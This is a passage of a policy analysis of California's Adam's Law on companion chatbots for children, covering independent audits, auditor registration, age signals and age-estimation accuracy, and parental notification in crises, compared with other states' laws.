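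The exemption reasonably answers the complaint that audits would burden startups disproportionately, but revenue is a poor measure of danger to children. The Assembly committee named Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as services explicitly marketed for needs such as friendship, romance or therapy. Companies of this kind are much more likely than Google or Meta to fall below the revenue threshold. A 13-year-old who joins a small romance app when the law takes effect will be an adult before its operator has to commission an audit.

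A large company might also avoid the audit requirement by running its chatbot through a subsidiary with little revenue. The audit section refers to the operator's gross revenue and doesn't mention parent companies or affiliates, so the company could argue that the subsidiary was exempt. A court might well disregard such an arrangement, but a state copying the law could prevent the argument by counting the whole corporate group's revenue.

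### AB 1405 and the two versions of the audit section

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on registering AI auditors. If AB 1405 had failed, a stand-alone version with its own rules for auditors would have applied. If AB 1405 became law and took effect by 1 January 2027, a shorter version would apply, leaving most of those rules to AB 1405.

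AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under California's usual timetable, AB 1405 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the shorter version of the audit section applies.

AB 1405 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. A registered auditor must:

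- have no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the operator;
- not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the operator during the previous 12 months;
- follow widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available";
- disclose the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the evidence it received.

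Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. Other applicants register by submitting information about themselves and their methods, and do not have to pass an examination. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

These are decent rules, but they will take effect too late to cover most of the first audits. Operators with chatbots already on the market must finish their first audits by 1 January 2029, the same day registration becomes mandatory. An audit completed in 2028 can therefore come from an unregistered firm, which is not bound by AB 1405's independence rules. The stand-alone version of Adam's Law would have filled this gap. It barred financial ties between auditor and operator, banned payment that depended on the results, and required auditors to demonstrate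 competence. It also required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The legislature's summary of the act still mentions the perjury rule, but the version that applies does not contain it.

That leaves only the definition of a child safety audit, which requires "an independent third-party auditor". A court would probably find that a firm owning part of the operator was not independent. It is less clear whether a court would say the same of a consultant that audited parental controls it had helped the operator design. This matters less if operators hire accounting firms, whose professional standards already require independence. The legislature could close the gap by making the stand-alone rules apply until the registry opens.

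AB 1405 is also unclear about what its "effective dates" are. It must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits under other laws that become operative before those dates. Adam's Law's audit section has no delay clause and becomes operative on 1 January 2027. If AB 1405's effective date is January 2027, this restriction doesn't apply to child safety audits. If it is January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, an auditor might argue that AB 1405 doesn't affect these audits. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of linking the two laws.

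The registry could also cause delays. The agency will start issuing registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. An operator planning to launch a new chatbot that month would need an audit first, perhaps before any auditor had a number. The cost of running the registry is also uncertain. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year, but that was for an earlier version of the bill.

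Another state could easily copy only the version of the audit section that applies in California. Its law would then require an independent audit without defining independence. A state without its own auditor registry would do better to copy the stand-alone version.

### How the legislature weakened the audit

Padilla had tried to require audits before. TechNet told the Assembly committee that early versions of SB 243 included an audit requirement, and that legislators removed it after the industry objected to the compliance burden and the risk of disclosing proprietary information. Adam's Law revived the idea, at first with a much stronger requirement than the one that passed.

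The April 2026 text required the Attorney General to write standards for auditors' independence, eligibility and procedures. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of that text also lists a yearly public report summarizing every audit, with compliance rates, common failings and advice for parents. Most of these provisions were still in the bill in late June.

| | Text in late June 2026 | Enacted law |
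|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, or earlier if a modification raises the risk |
| Rules for auditors | Regulations by the Attorney General | AB 1405, compulsory from 2029 |
| Full report | Sent to the Attorney General every time | Available to the Attorney General for cause |
| Public information | Yearly report by the Attorney General on all audits | A high-level summary by each operator |
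| Researchers | Access to anonymized, aggregated audit data | No special access |
| Smaller operators | Covered | Exempt until 2032 if revenue is below $500 million |

The bill changed in stages, according to the successive summaries that CalMatters (2026) reproduces. One set of amendments removed the annual risk assessments and the yearly public report but still required each full audit report to go to the Attorney General. The next set instead gave the Attorney General access to the reports only for cause. Between these two sets of amendments, the bill briefly included a broader duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a child, which was also removed.

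Industry opposition explains some of these changes. TechNet objected to giving the state proprietary information, even in confidence, and the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the legislature rather than the Attorney General to define the audit's role. But not every change was a concession to companies, since Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger bill, had recommended audits every two years. Cost may also have mattered, because the Senate appropriations committee expected the public report to bring "major costs annually" for the Attorney General.

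The loss of the yearly public report probably matters most. A parent comparing two chatbots will now have to rely on summaries the companies post, with no common format and no official account of which failings are widespread. The loss of automatic reporting also makes the Attorney General's work harder. A weak audit may contain the evidence that would justify asking for the full report, but the office will first see only the operator's summary.

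### What the other states require

None of the other four states requires chatbot operators to hire an outside auditor. New York's 2026 law leaves enforcement of its feature bans to the attorney general, and the state's 2025 law relies on disclosures and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon and Georgia depend on officials to discover violations, and Oregon also depends on harmed users.

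In most chatbot laws, the closest thing to an audit is a duty to publish information about crisis protocols. SB 243's rules on protocols and referral counts are one example, and Washington's 2026 chatbot law similarly requires operators to publish their protocols and a yearly count of referrals. These counts are easy to produce but hard to interpret. A high count could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that it shows a hotline number whenever someone mentions sadness. An auditor could find out which, if the operator's records were good enough.

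Tobey and colleagues found disclosures, safeguards for minors and crisis protocols across twelve states' laws, which suggests that audits are not yet a usual requirement. A legislature can adopt those three measures without creating a market for auditors or paying officials to read their findings.

There is some demand for audits outside California, however. In their letter to AI developers, 42 state attorneys general asked the companies to allow independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. Their request is closer to California's June draft than to the enacted law. Attorneys general don't write their states' statutes, but their support could help a legislator who wanted to go further than California.

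### Whether California's audit is the first

The governor's office described the law's child safety audits for companion chatbots as the nation's first, TechSpot reported. The claim seems correct for laws written specifically about companion chatbots, but it is wrong about the "annual" assessments the office mentioned alongside the audits. The office also claimed that AB 1405 and a companion law, SB 813, set the nation's first standards for third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to assess AI systems, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains.

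California's framework was not the first American attempt to regulate AI audits, though it covers many more kinds of AI than New York City's Local Law 144. That law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, required employers to obtain independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The city's rules specified how auditors should calculate differences in outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The European Union had gone further with its Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Those audits cover, among other things, the companies' duties to protect minors.

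### Evidence from earlier audit laws

*AB 1405* (2025), the Assembly committee's analysis of that year's version of the bill, describes third-party audits as a way to "sow trust" in AI systems. Companies benefit from trust even if an audit doesn't make a product safer, so the results of government-mandated audits are more important evidence.

New York City's experience with required audits of hiring tools is discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit results and notices that the city's Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some did not use hiring tools that it covered. But employers decided for themselves whether their tools qualified, which is a serious flaw because an outsider could not tell an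 employer that was ignoring the law from one to which it did not apply.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's audit law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An audit requirement achieves little if the agency enforcing it cannot recognize a missing or inadequate audit.

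California's design avoids some of these problems. Operators must send summaries to the Attorney General, so a missing audit should be easier to notice than it was in New York City, where employers only had to post their results. Until 2032, the revenue threshold keeps the list of companies to check fairly short. But operators will still be the first to judge whether their product is a companion chatbot, whether a modification is substantial and whether it increases the risk. After 2032, the Attorney General may have far more operators to track. The Senate appropriations committee cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide and said nobody had an objective count of those in California.

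The European audits are a closer comparison because they examine large consumer platforms and their internal controls. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an audit every year. They publish the auditor's report, with confidential information redacted, so anyone can read the auditor's conclusions and not only the company's summary. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

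The Chamber's coalition told California legislators that the European audits were expensive and led to "a continuous loop of auditing". This is plausible, since a company audited yearly may still be fixing one year's problems when the next audit begins. But the coalition has an interest in the matter and was opposing a draft that required yearly audits. California's two-year cycle gives companies more time. It is harder to say whether the European audits have made children safer. They began alongside European Commission investigations and the threat of fines up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so an improvement in a platform's behavior might have little to do with its audits.

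### Paying the auditor, setting standards and keeping secrets

Operators will choose and pay their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

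The experiment suggests that how auditors are paid and selected matters a great deal, although auditing a chatbot differs from measuring smokestack emissions and large accounting firms have reputations to protect. California left both payment and selection to the operator. AB 1405's independence rules cover conflicts such as shareholdings and previous jobs but expressly allow reasonable payment from the company under audit. A state that wanted more reliable audits could have officials assign the auditors and collect the fees from operators. It could also repeat a sample of audits, which would cost less than repeating them all and would still give auditors a reason to be careful.

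Another problem is the lack of settled standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and SB 813 because they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some merit, because two competent auditors could disagree about what counts as excessive flattery or severe emotional harm to a reasonable child, and AB 1405 does not specify which standard to use.

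But much of an Adam's Law audit doesn't depend on such judgments. An auditor can check whether a child's account stops after an hour, whether notifications are off and whether a crisis line is easy to reach. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants argued that its members already do AI-related assurance work. Waiting for perfect standards would also delay the experience auditors need to develop them. A reasonable compromise would be to require firm conclusions on the measurable rules from the start and ask auditors to explain their methods for the rest.

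TechNet argued more broadly that outside audits do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes than robust internal evaluation. That may be true of a company that has a strong safety team and is willing to delay a release. But parents and regulators have difficulty knowing which companies fit that description, and a company's own evaluation cannot settle the question. New York City's experience supports TechNet's skepticism about audits, but it does not show that internal evaluation would have worked better.

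Companies also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. An audit might reveal how to get around a safeguard, or contain details of children's conversations. Redactions would deal with most of this, as they do in Europe, while still letting the public see the auditor's main conclusions. California instead lets each operator decide how to present those conclusions. If one of the first summaries turns out to have hidden a serious failing, legislators will have a strong argument for restoring the full reports they removed in August.

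## How must a company find out whether a user is a child?

SB 243 gave operators no reason to ask how old their users were. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong contrast this with many other state chatbot laws, under which an operator's duties still depend on what it knows about a user's age.

The rule is short because it borrows its methods from two other California laws. AB 1043 creates the age signal, and SB 976, a 2024 law, restricts addictive social media feeds for children. The legislature didn't have to write a third age standard, but the borrowing produces some odd results and makes this part of Adam's Law hard for another state to copy.

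### Protecting everyone instead of checking ages

An operator that doesn't want to check ages can apply the crisis protocol, default settings, conduct limits, and data and advertising rules to all its users. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the operator may then change the default settings only for someone it has "actual knowledge" is not a child. For adults it doesn't know to be adults, the chatbot would keep no memory across conversations, and they would have to stop after an hour.

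That exception covers only the default settings. On a plain reading, the conduct limits would apply even to users the operator knows are adults. A recipe chatbot could still operate under those limits, but a romance app could not, because it would have to take reasonable measures to avoid simulating romantic interest in any user.

Operators would probably prefer to give adult features to users who have shown they are adults and child protections to everyone else. The law refers to determining the age of "a user", which suggests that an operator can make this choice separately for each user. This seems the most sensible reading, but the text isn't conclusive.

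The option of protecting everyone also fits badly with the law's definition of an operator, which for most duties covers only companies that admit children after determining users' ages. A company that protects everyone never determines anyone's age, so it could argue that it doesn't have to carry out a risk assessment or an audit. A court would probably reject that argument, since the company clearly admits children. Another state could avoid the problem by applying those duties to any company that doesn't exclude children.

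### The age signal

When people use a chatbot through an app, the age check will mostly consist of receiving a signal from their phone or computer under AB 1043. Newsom signed that law in October 2025 and signed a bill amending it, AB 1856, on the same day as Adam's Law. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists both AB 1043 and SB 976 among the laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

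Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the signal works as follows:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user. The person answering should be an adult or the user's parent.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
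4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The developer learns the user's age bracket but not their birth date. The brackets suit Adam's Law fairly well because some of its rules, such as those on memory, change at 16.

A developer must normally treat the signal as the main evidence of a user's age. But if the developer has its own "clear and convincing information" that the user is older or younger, it must rely on that instead. This exception matters more for chatbots than for most apps because users tell chatbots about themselves. A user whose phone identifies her as an adult may tell the chatbot that she has just started ninth grade. It is unclear whether one such remark is clear and convincing, since people also joke, write fiction and ask questions for their children. An operator would find it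 much harder to dismiss a long series of conversations about school, parents and a fifteenth birthday.

AB 1043 doesn't require developers to search conversations for evidence that a user is a child. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply also isn't liable for an incorrect age signal. A careful company that searches anyway could therefore end up with more responsibility than a careless one, because it would find more evidence that users identified as adults are children.

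The signal describes the device's main user, who may not be the person holding it. If a father sets up a tablet as his own and lends it to his 9-year-old, the chatbot app will receive a signal that the user is an adult. AB 1043 imposes no liability for this kind of sharing.

AB 1043 separately requires developers to request the age signal, so an operator that makes an app must do so even if it gives every user the protections meant for children. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation of AB 1043 and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, half the penalties in Adam's Law. An operator that never requested the signal might face penalties under both laws.

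### Browsers, older devices and the social media law

A chatbot's website does not receive an age signal when someone opens it in a browser. Some computers won't send the signal at all, because AB 1856 exempts open-source operating systems. If the signal can't establish a user's age, Adam's Law requires the operator to rely on the age determination required by SB 976.

SB 976 prohibits social media companies from showing addictive feeds to children without a parent's consent. From January 2027, unless a parent has consented, a company must either actually know that a user is an adult or have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor" before showing them such a feed. Eichen and Leong read Adam's Law as holding chatbot operators to the same standard. The wording of Adam's Law is slightly awkward because a chatbot operator may never have made a determination under SB 976, but it is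 hard to see what else the legislature could have meant.

The social media standard will also matter for many app users, at least at first. Adam's Law's age rule begins on 1 January 2027, but companies that make operating systems have until July 2027 to ask for the ages of people who use devices set up before 2027. Developers have until the same date to request signals for many apps that people have already downloaded. In January, an operator may therefore have no signal for perhaps most of an existing chatbot's users, and will have to use SB 976's standard or treat them as children.

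The Attorney General has not finished the regulations that explain this standard. They were due by 1 January 2027, but in late November the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments on its May proposal, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office, the Office of Administrative Law, then has 30 working days to review the regulations. If it used all that time, its review of regulations submitted in December would not end until January. In the meantime, operators would still have to make a reasonable determination without final rules on what is reasonable.

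The May proposal leaves the choice of method largely to the operator. Eichen and Leong list facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic techniques that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that a method must be reasonably effective at identifying people under 18, give consistent results and allow testing that yields an accuracy rate. The operator must publish that rate. The proposal does not count any of the following as a reasonable determination:

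- the user's own statement that they are an adult;
- an age limit in the terms of service;
- a payment method that children can also use;
- a face scan without reasonable measures against photographs and recorded video;
- an inconclusive result.

Operators would also have to offer an alternative to government identification and let users appeal. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) puts the average first-year cost of age assurance at $82,707 for operators with the most users. That is trivial for Google but not for a two-person startup. The department expects costs to fall as outside firms compete to sell age checks.

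It is unclear how many of these requirements would apply to chatbots. Adam's Law refers only to SB 976's age determination and doesn't mention published accuracy rates or appeals. The Attorney General could treat all the requirements as part of a reasonable determination, while an operator could argue that Adam's Law adopted only the standard for determining age. A clause in the final regulations might resolve this, if the Attorney General has the authority to write it.

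### A typed birth date is enough for the app but not for the website

The signal is based on the age someone enters when setting up the device, which nobody has to check. Under the proposed SB 976 regulations, the same statement made directly to a website would not count as proof of adulthood. The department says it has reviewed studies in which users' claims to be adults proved inaccurate. But it also proposes to let operators rely on an adult signal without further checks, unless they have clear and convincing information that the user is a child.

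The department had little choice, because AB 1043 treats the signal as actual knowledge. There is also a reasonable argument for trusting the signal more than an ordinary age question, since a parent who sets up a 10-year-old's first phone has no particular reason to lie, and the child cannot give a new answer each time an app asks. Developers are also not allowed to prompt users to change their age. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes the system as one in which parents configure the devices their children use.

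The argument is much weaker for a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone or buys a used laptop. The law defines the account holder as an adult or a parent but doesn't require the operating system to check that the account holder is one. If she enters a false birth date, every app that requests the signal will receive the same wrong information.

A teenager willing to lie can therefore get in more easily through the app, even though the app is where the operator gets its official age signal. A false adult signal from the app can also let the teenager skip the website's stricter check. AB 1043 originally gave developers knowledge of a user's age across all of an app's platforms and points of access (California Legislature, *AB-1043 Age verification signals*, 2025). AB 1856 narrowed this wording, but a signal still carries over when the user logs in to the developer's website from the same device.

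Operators that choose to apply the child protections to every user need actual knowledge that someone is an adult before they can change that person's default settings. Oddly, an unverified birth date passed on by a phone counts as actual knowledge, but a successful face scan might count only as a reasonable determination. The legislature could easily fix this by accepting a reasonable determination as well.

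### New York and Colorado

New York's 2026 law does not use a device signal. Under the New York State Senate bill, if the operator hasn't determined a user's age by a permitted method, the user gets the same protection as a known child. The operator can let everyone use the chatbot without an age check if it leaves out the features banned for children.

The permitted methods come from the rules under the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, New York's counterpart to SB 976. New York's attorney general released those rules on 28 July 2026. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a detailed framework for judging whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy, with no particular technology required. California has yet to finish its equivalent rules.

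The SAFE rules take effect on 25 January 2027, 24 days after the chatbot law. The law has a temporary standard for the gap, under which:

- a method must reasonably guard against circumvention and limit how much information the operator keeps;
- an operator can accept a user's own word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult;
- the operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

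This standard might not end on 25 January. It applies "to the extent" that the SAFE rules or the attorney general's additional rules for chatbots are not in effect, and there are no additional rules yet. The more natural reading is that the SAFE rules will replace the temporary standard on any subject they cover.

The temporary standard does not guarantee that people without identity documents can prove their age. An operator could offer two methods that both require a government document, as long as one hid the user's identity from the operator. California's proposed rules would prevent this by barring operators from making government identification the only method.

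A California-style signal that a user is an adult would probably not satisfy New York's temporary standard, because it rests on someone's unverified statement. New York would probably accept a signal that the user is a child, since it accepts a user's own statement that they are a minor, and a signal from a parent is at least as good.

Colorado also requires operators to estimate ages, and its 2026 law applies to any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. They read the Colorado attorney general's draft rules, released in August, as accepting largely the same techniques as California's proposal. A company could therefore buy one age estimation system for its website and use it in both states. This is some evidence that the two states are converging on age checks, although Colorado passed its law before Adam's Law was final.

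### Oregon, Georgia and New Jersey

Oregon and Georgia give operators more freedom because their laws use knowledge triggers. An operator with no reason to think a user is a child doesn't have to check by scanning the user's face or asking for an identity document.

A knowledge trigger costs little and doesn't require adults to prove their age. It may also work better for chatbots than for most websites, because a teenager who uses a companion app every night will probably mention school or her age eventually. A rule that covers operators with reason to think a user is a child is also stronger than SB 243's, which required the operator to know that the user was a child.

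The main problem is that the trigger gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. An operator that runs software to predict ages will have reason to think that some users are children, and will therefore have duties toward them. A competitor that stores conversations without analyzing them can say that it had no reason to suspect that any user was a child. Officials could reply that the competitor's own records contained the evidence, but they would have to prove this one user at a time, probably after something had gone wrong.

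New Jersey's Kids Code avoids this problem by considering a service's whole audience, even if the provider hasn't identified any particular user as a child. But the law doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

### One 15-year-old in five states

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a companion app in October 2027, when all these laws will be in effect. The app allows children and meets the definitions in all four chatbot laws. Her mother set up her phone with the girl's real birth date, and we assume the phone sends an age signal only in California. The girl also opens the chatbot's website on a library computer without logging in.

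| State | In the app on her phone | On the website at the library |
|---|---|---|
| California | The signal shows that she is 13 to 15, so she gets the child protections | There is no signal, so the operator must give her the child protections unless it reasonably determines that she is an adult |
| New York | The operator may not offer the banned features unless a permitted check shows that she is an adult | The same |
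| Oregon | No check; most child protections begin when the operator has reason to think she is a child | The same, but the operator has less to go on because she is not logged in |
| Georgia | The same as in Oregon | The same as in Oregon |
| New Jersey | No chatbot law requires a check | The same |

If she logged in at the library in California, the operator would probably have to treat her as a child immediately. AB 1856 is less clear about log-ins from a different device, but a company that had stored her age bracket with her account would have trouble claiming it didn't know it.

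Now suppose she set up the phone herself and entered a birth date that made her 19. In California, the app would receive an adult signal and could give her the adult version, unless the operator had clear and convincing information that she was younger. The library website would still have to test her age. In New York, the false birth date should not get her adult access to either the app or the website. California's system works best when a parent has set up the device, while New York's better protects a child whose parent was not involved.

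### How accurate are age estimates near 18?

Much age checking depends on software that estimates age from a face, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from government databases. On visa photographs that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3. Errors were almost always larger for women's and girls' faces, and no algorithm was best in every situation.

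An average error of about three years is impressive for an estimate from a photograph, but it can misclassify people close to a legal age limit. The table shows the chance that the software would classify a person as an adult, first with the average error NIST found and then with about half that error. It assumes that the software is equally likely to guess too high or too low and that its errors follow a bell curve.

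| Real age | Average error of 3.1 years, must look 18 | Average error of 1.5 years, must look 18 | Average error of 3.1 years, must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15½ | 26% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 17½ | 45% | 40% | 3% |
| 21½ | 82% | 97% | 18% |

These figures are illustrations, not test results. NIST's average covers people of all ages, and real errors vary with age, lighting and image quality. Newer software is probably more accurate, but that helps much more with 15-year-olds than with people about to turn 18. No algorithm can reliably tell from appearance whether someone turned 18 yesterday or will turn 18 tomorrow.

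An operator can let fewer children through by requiring users to look at least 25 and offering another check to anyone who looks younger. In the example, this would stop nearly all 15-year-olds, but about four in five 21-year-olds would have to prove their age another way, such as with a document. The threshold therefore matters at least as much as the software. California's proposal would require checks to be reasonably effective but sets no minimum accuracy rate, so operators would largely choose the threshold themselves. Outsiders could compare operators if each one published accuracy rates for 16- and 17-year-olds separately, not just one average for all children.

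If a method of checking age has known error rates that vary by a characteristic such as sex or race, the proposal requires the operator to take reasonable steps to reduce the problem. NIST's results suggest that many face scans would fall under this rule.

### Privacy and anonymity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes age checks in general. In March 2026 it called age-check mandates "unnecessary and unconstitutional barriers" for adults and young people alike. It argued that no available method fully protects private information, gives everyone access and handles sensitive data safely. EFF (2025) also objected to the use of identity documents, telling California's Department of Justice that 18% of Black American adults have no driver's license.

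A press release from Padilla's office on the California State Senate website calls the age signal "privacy protective", which is a fair description of how it handles data. The app receives one of four age brackets, the operating system may send only the minimum information necessary, and neither may share the signal for other purposes. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* notes that the law doesn't require photo identification, and lists Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI as supporters. Their support isn't surprising, because the law lets an app developer learn a user's age range without running its own check.

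EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after the bill's author exempted open-source operating systems and abandoned language that would have expanded the law. But EFF still maintained in July that AB 1043 threatens anonymity, privacy and security. Even a system that sends very little data makes it normal for a device to report something about its owner to every app.

The stronger objection is to checking users who have no age signal. Someone may use a chatbot in a browser without an account in order to stay anonymous, perhaps to ask about an illness, a pregnancy or a violent partner. That person is the most likely to be asked for a face scan or a document. A leak that linked their identity to the conversation could do more harm than one that revealed their social media feed.

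Some privacy advocates disagree with EFF. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that has supported SB 976 since it passed, endorsed the proposed regulations. EPIC (2026) said they aligned strongly with the privacy and free speech principles it had urged the state to follow, but recommended further changes. The proposal would require operators to collect no more data than necessary, use it only for the age check and delete it immediately afterward. EPIC's support suggests that a state can write rules for age checks that some privacy experts will accept.

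Adam's Law has no deletion rule of its own for age data. Its limits on selling and sharing personal information protect only child users, so they would not cover the face scan of an adult who passed the check. Unless SB 976's data rules apply to chatbot operators along with its age standard, adults will have to rely on California's general privacy law. New York's chatbot law is better on this point because it bars operators from using age data for anything except checking age, and it requires them to delete the data immediately unless another law requires them to keep it.

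Strict limits on reusing age data can also lead to more age checks. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that SB 976 lets companies use age data to comply with other applicable laws, but the proposed regulations would allow its use only for complying with SB 976. A company such as Meta, which runs both social networks and chatbots, might then have to check the same person twice. Keeping only the result, such as "over 18", and deleting the scan or document would protect privacy better than collecting everything again.

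The best reply to the privacy objection may be to let people decline the age check. Under New York's law, an adult who refuses can still use a chatbot that lacks the banned features. California's option of protecting everyone could work the same way if operators are allowed to apply it to individual users. An adult who declined would then have time limits and a more reserved chatbot with no memory. Those limits would matter little to someone with one private question, but more to someone who relies on a chatbot for hours of work.

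### Which model could another state copy?

A state that copied the age rule in Adam's Law word for word would be citing two laws it doesn't have, AB 1043 and SB 976. It could pass its own version of AB 1043, but it would then be regulating operating systems and app stores as well as chatbots. It would also need something like SB 976's standard for websites. Wicks might welcome another state's version of AB 1043, but a legislator who wanted only a chatbot bill would probably look for a simpler rule.

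*FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025) contrasts California's approach with laws in Utah and Texas that require app stores to verify a user's age by a commercially reasonable or similar method. Where such a law is in force, it could give chatbot apps better evidence of a user's age than California's signal does, but users would give up more privacy. It would not help when someone uses a chatbot through a website.

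Apple and Google could make the signal available nationwide whether or not other states require it. That might affect operators in Oregon and Georgia, because receiving a child signal would give them reason to think the user was a child. But AB 1856 bars anyone from requesting a signal unless AB 1043 or another applicable law requires it. A state that wants chatbot operators to use the signal would therefore do well to require this expressly.

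A knowledge trigger is the easiest rule to copy, and legislatures in Oregon and Georgia have passed one. But it doesn't make operators find out who is a child, so it would leave out the main thing Adam's Law adds to SB 243. Colorado's duty to estimate ages would do more and doesn't depend on a device signal, but a state copying it would also need detailed rules or a clear standard in the statute.

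New York's temporary standard is probably the best model for a state that doesn't have one yet. It is only a few lines long, covers apps and websites equally, and can apply before the attorney general has written any rules. A state could improve it by requiring at least one method that needs no government document, and by accepting a device signal as evidence that someone is a child but not as proof that someone is an adult. It could then apply the chatbot protections in Adam's Law to every user who had not passed the check.

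## When must a parent be told, and what can a parent control?

Once an operator knows that a user is a child, Adam's Law gives the child's parents some control over the chatbot. These controls are stricter than any in the other four states' laws. Parents may also be warned in an emergency, but an operator can usually comply with the law without contacting them.

### What an operator must do about a threat of suicide

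In the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, an operator's crisis protocol for children must include a timely, clear referral to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. A further duty begins if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the parent's account is linked to the child's and the notice would not risk serious harm to the child;
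- give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988, the national suicide and crisis line, or with a similar helpline.

An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child that it is doing so.

The law requires an operator to take only "at least one" of the listed measures. If an operator concluded that a 13-year-old meant to kill himself that night, it could comply with this part of the law by showing him a button that calls 988, without telling his mother, even if it had her linked account on file. The button adds little, because the operator must refer the child to a crisis service anyway and 988 is easy to dial.

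An operator that chooses the crisis line does not have to notify a parent, although the press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" among the bill's requirements where there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. That description would have been roughly right for earlier drafts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis on LegiScan, the bill then gave operators 12 hours to notify a linked parent once a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Harm included severe emotional harm, financial harm and serious invasions of privacy, so parents would have heard about much more than suicide threats.

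The legislature could have dropped the twelve-hour deadline and narrowed the trigger without making notice optional. Both changes have some benefit. Twelve hours is far too long if a child plans to die that night, and "as soon as practicable" should mean faster notice from an operator that does notify parents. The narrower trigger spares parents frequent alerts about lesser problems.

The duty also depends on the operator's own determination. The law doesn't define "credible" or "imminent", or specify how closely an operator must examine an alarming conversation before deciding. An operator that has trained staff review such conversations will make this determination much more often than one that relies only on a keyword filter. Adam's Law removed the knowledge trigger for age but in effect added one to the crisis protocol. SB 243's protocol partly makes up for this, because it requires a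 crisis referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, whether or not the threat is imminent.

### After a death or serious self-harm

A separate section does require operators to notify a parent, but only when they know that a child user has died or engaged in serious self-harm. They must do so as soon as practicable, "if practicable", even if the parent has no linked account. For at least three years, they must also keep, in exportable form, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. They may not delete the child's account during that time.

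For a bereaved family, the records may be the only way to learn what the chatbot told their child. But the section's wording leaves some doubt about when it applies. The operator must know of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". If this phrase describes how the operator found out, the section would almost never cover a death, because a child who has died cannot tell the chatbot. If it describes the cause of the harm, the operator would have to accept that its product contributed to it before the duty applied. The legislature could fix both problems by deleting the phrase.

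Before harm occurs, an operator may not count a notice to a parent as compliance if the notice would put the child in serious danger. Strangely, the text has no such exception after serious self-harm. If a girl tells a chatbot that she badly injured herself last week and that her father beats her, the operator could have to contact a parent. The operator might be able to contact her mother instead, or argue that a dangerous notice is not "practicable", but the law should make the exception explicit.

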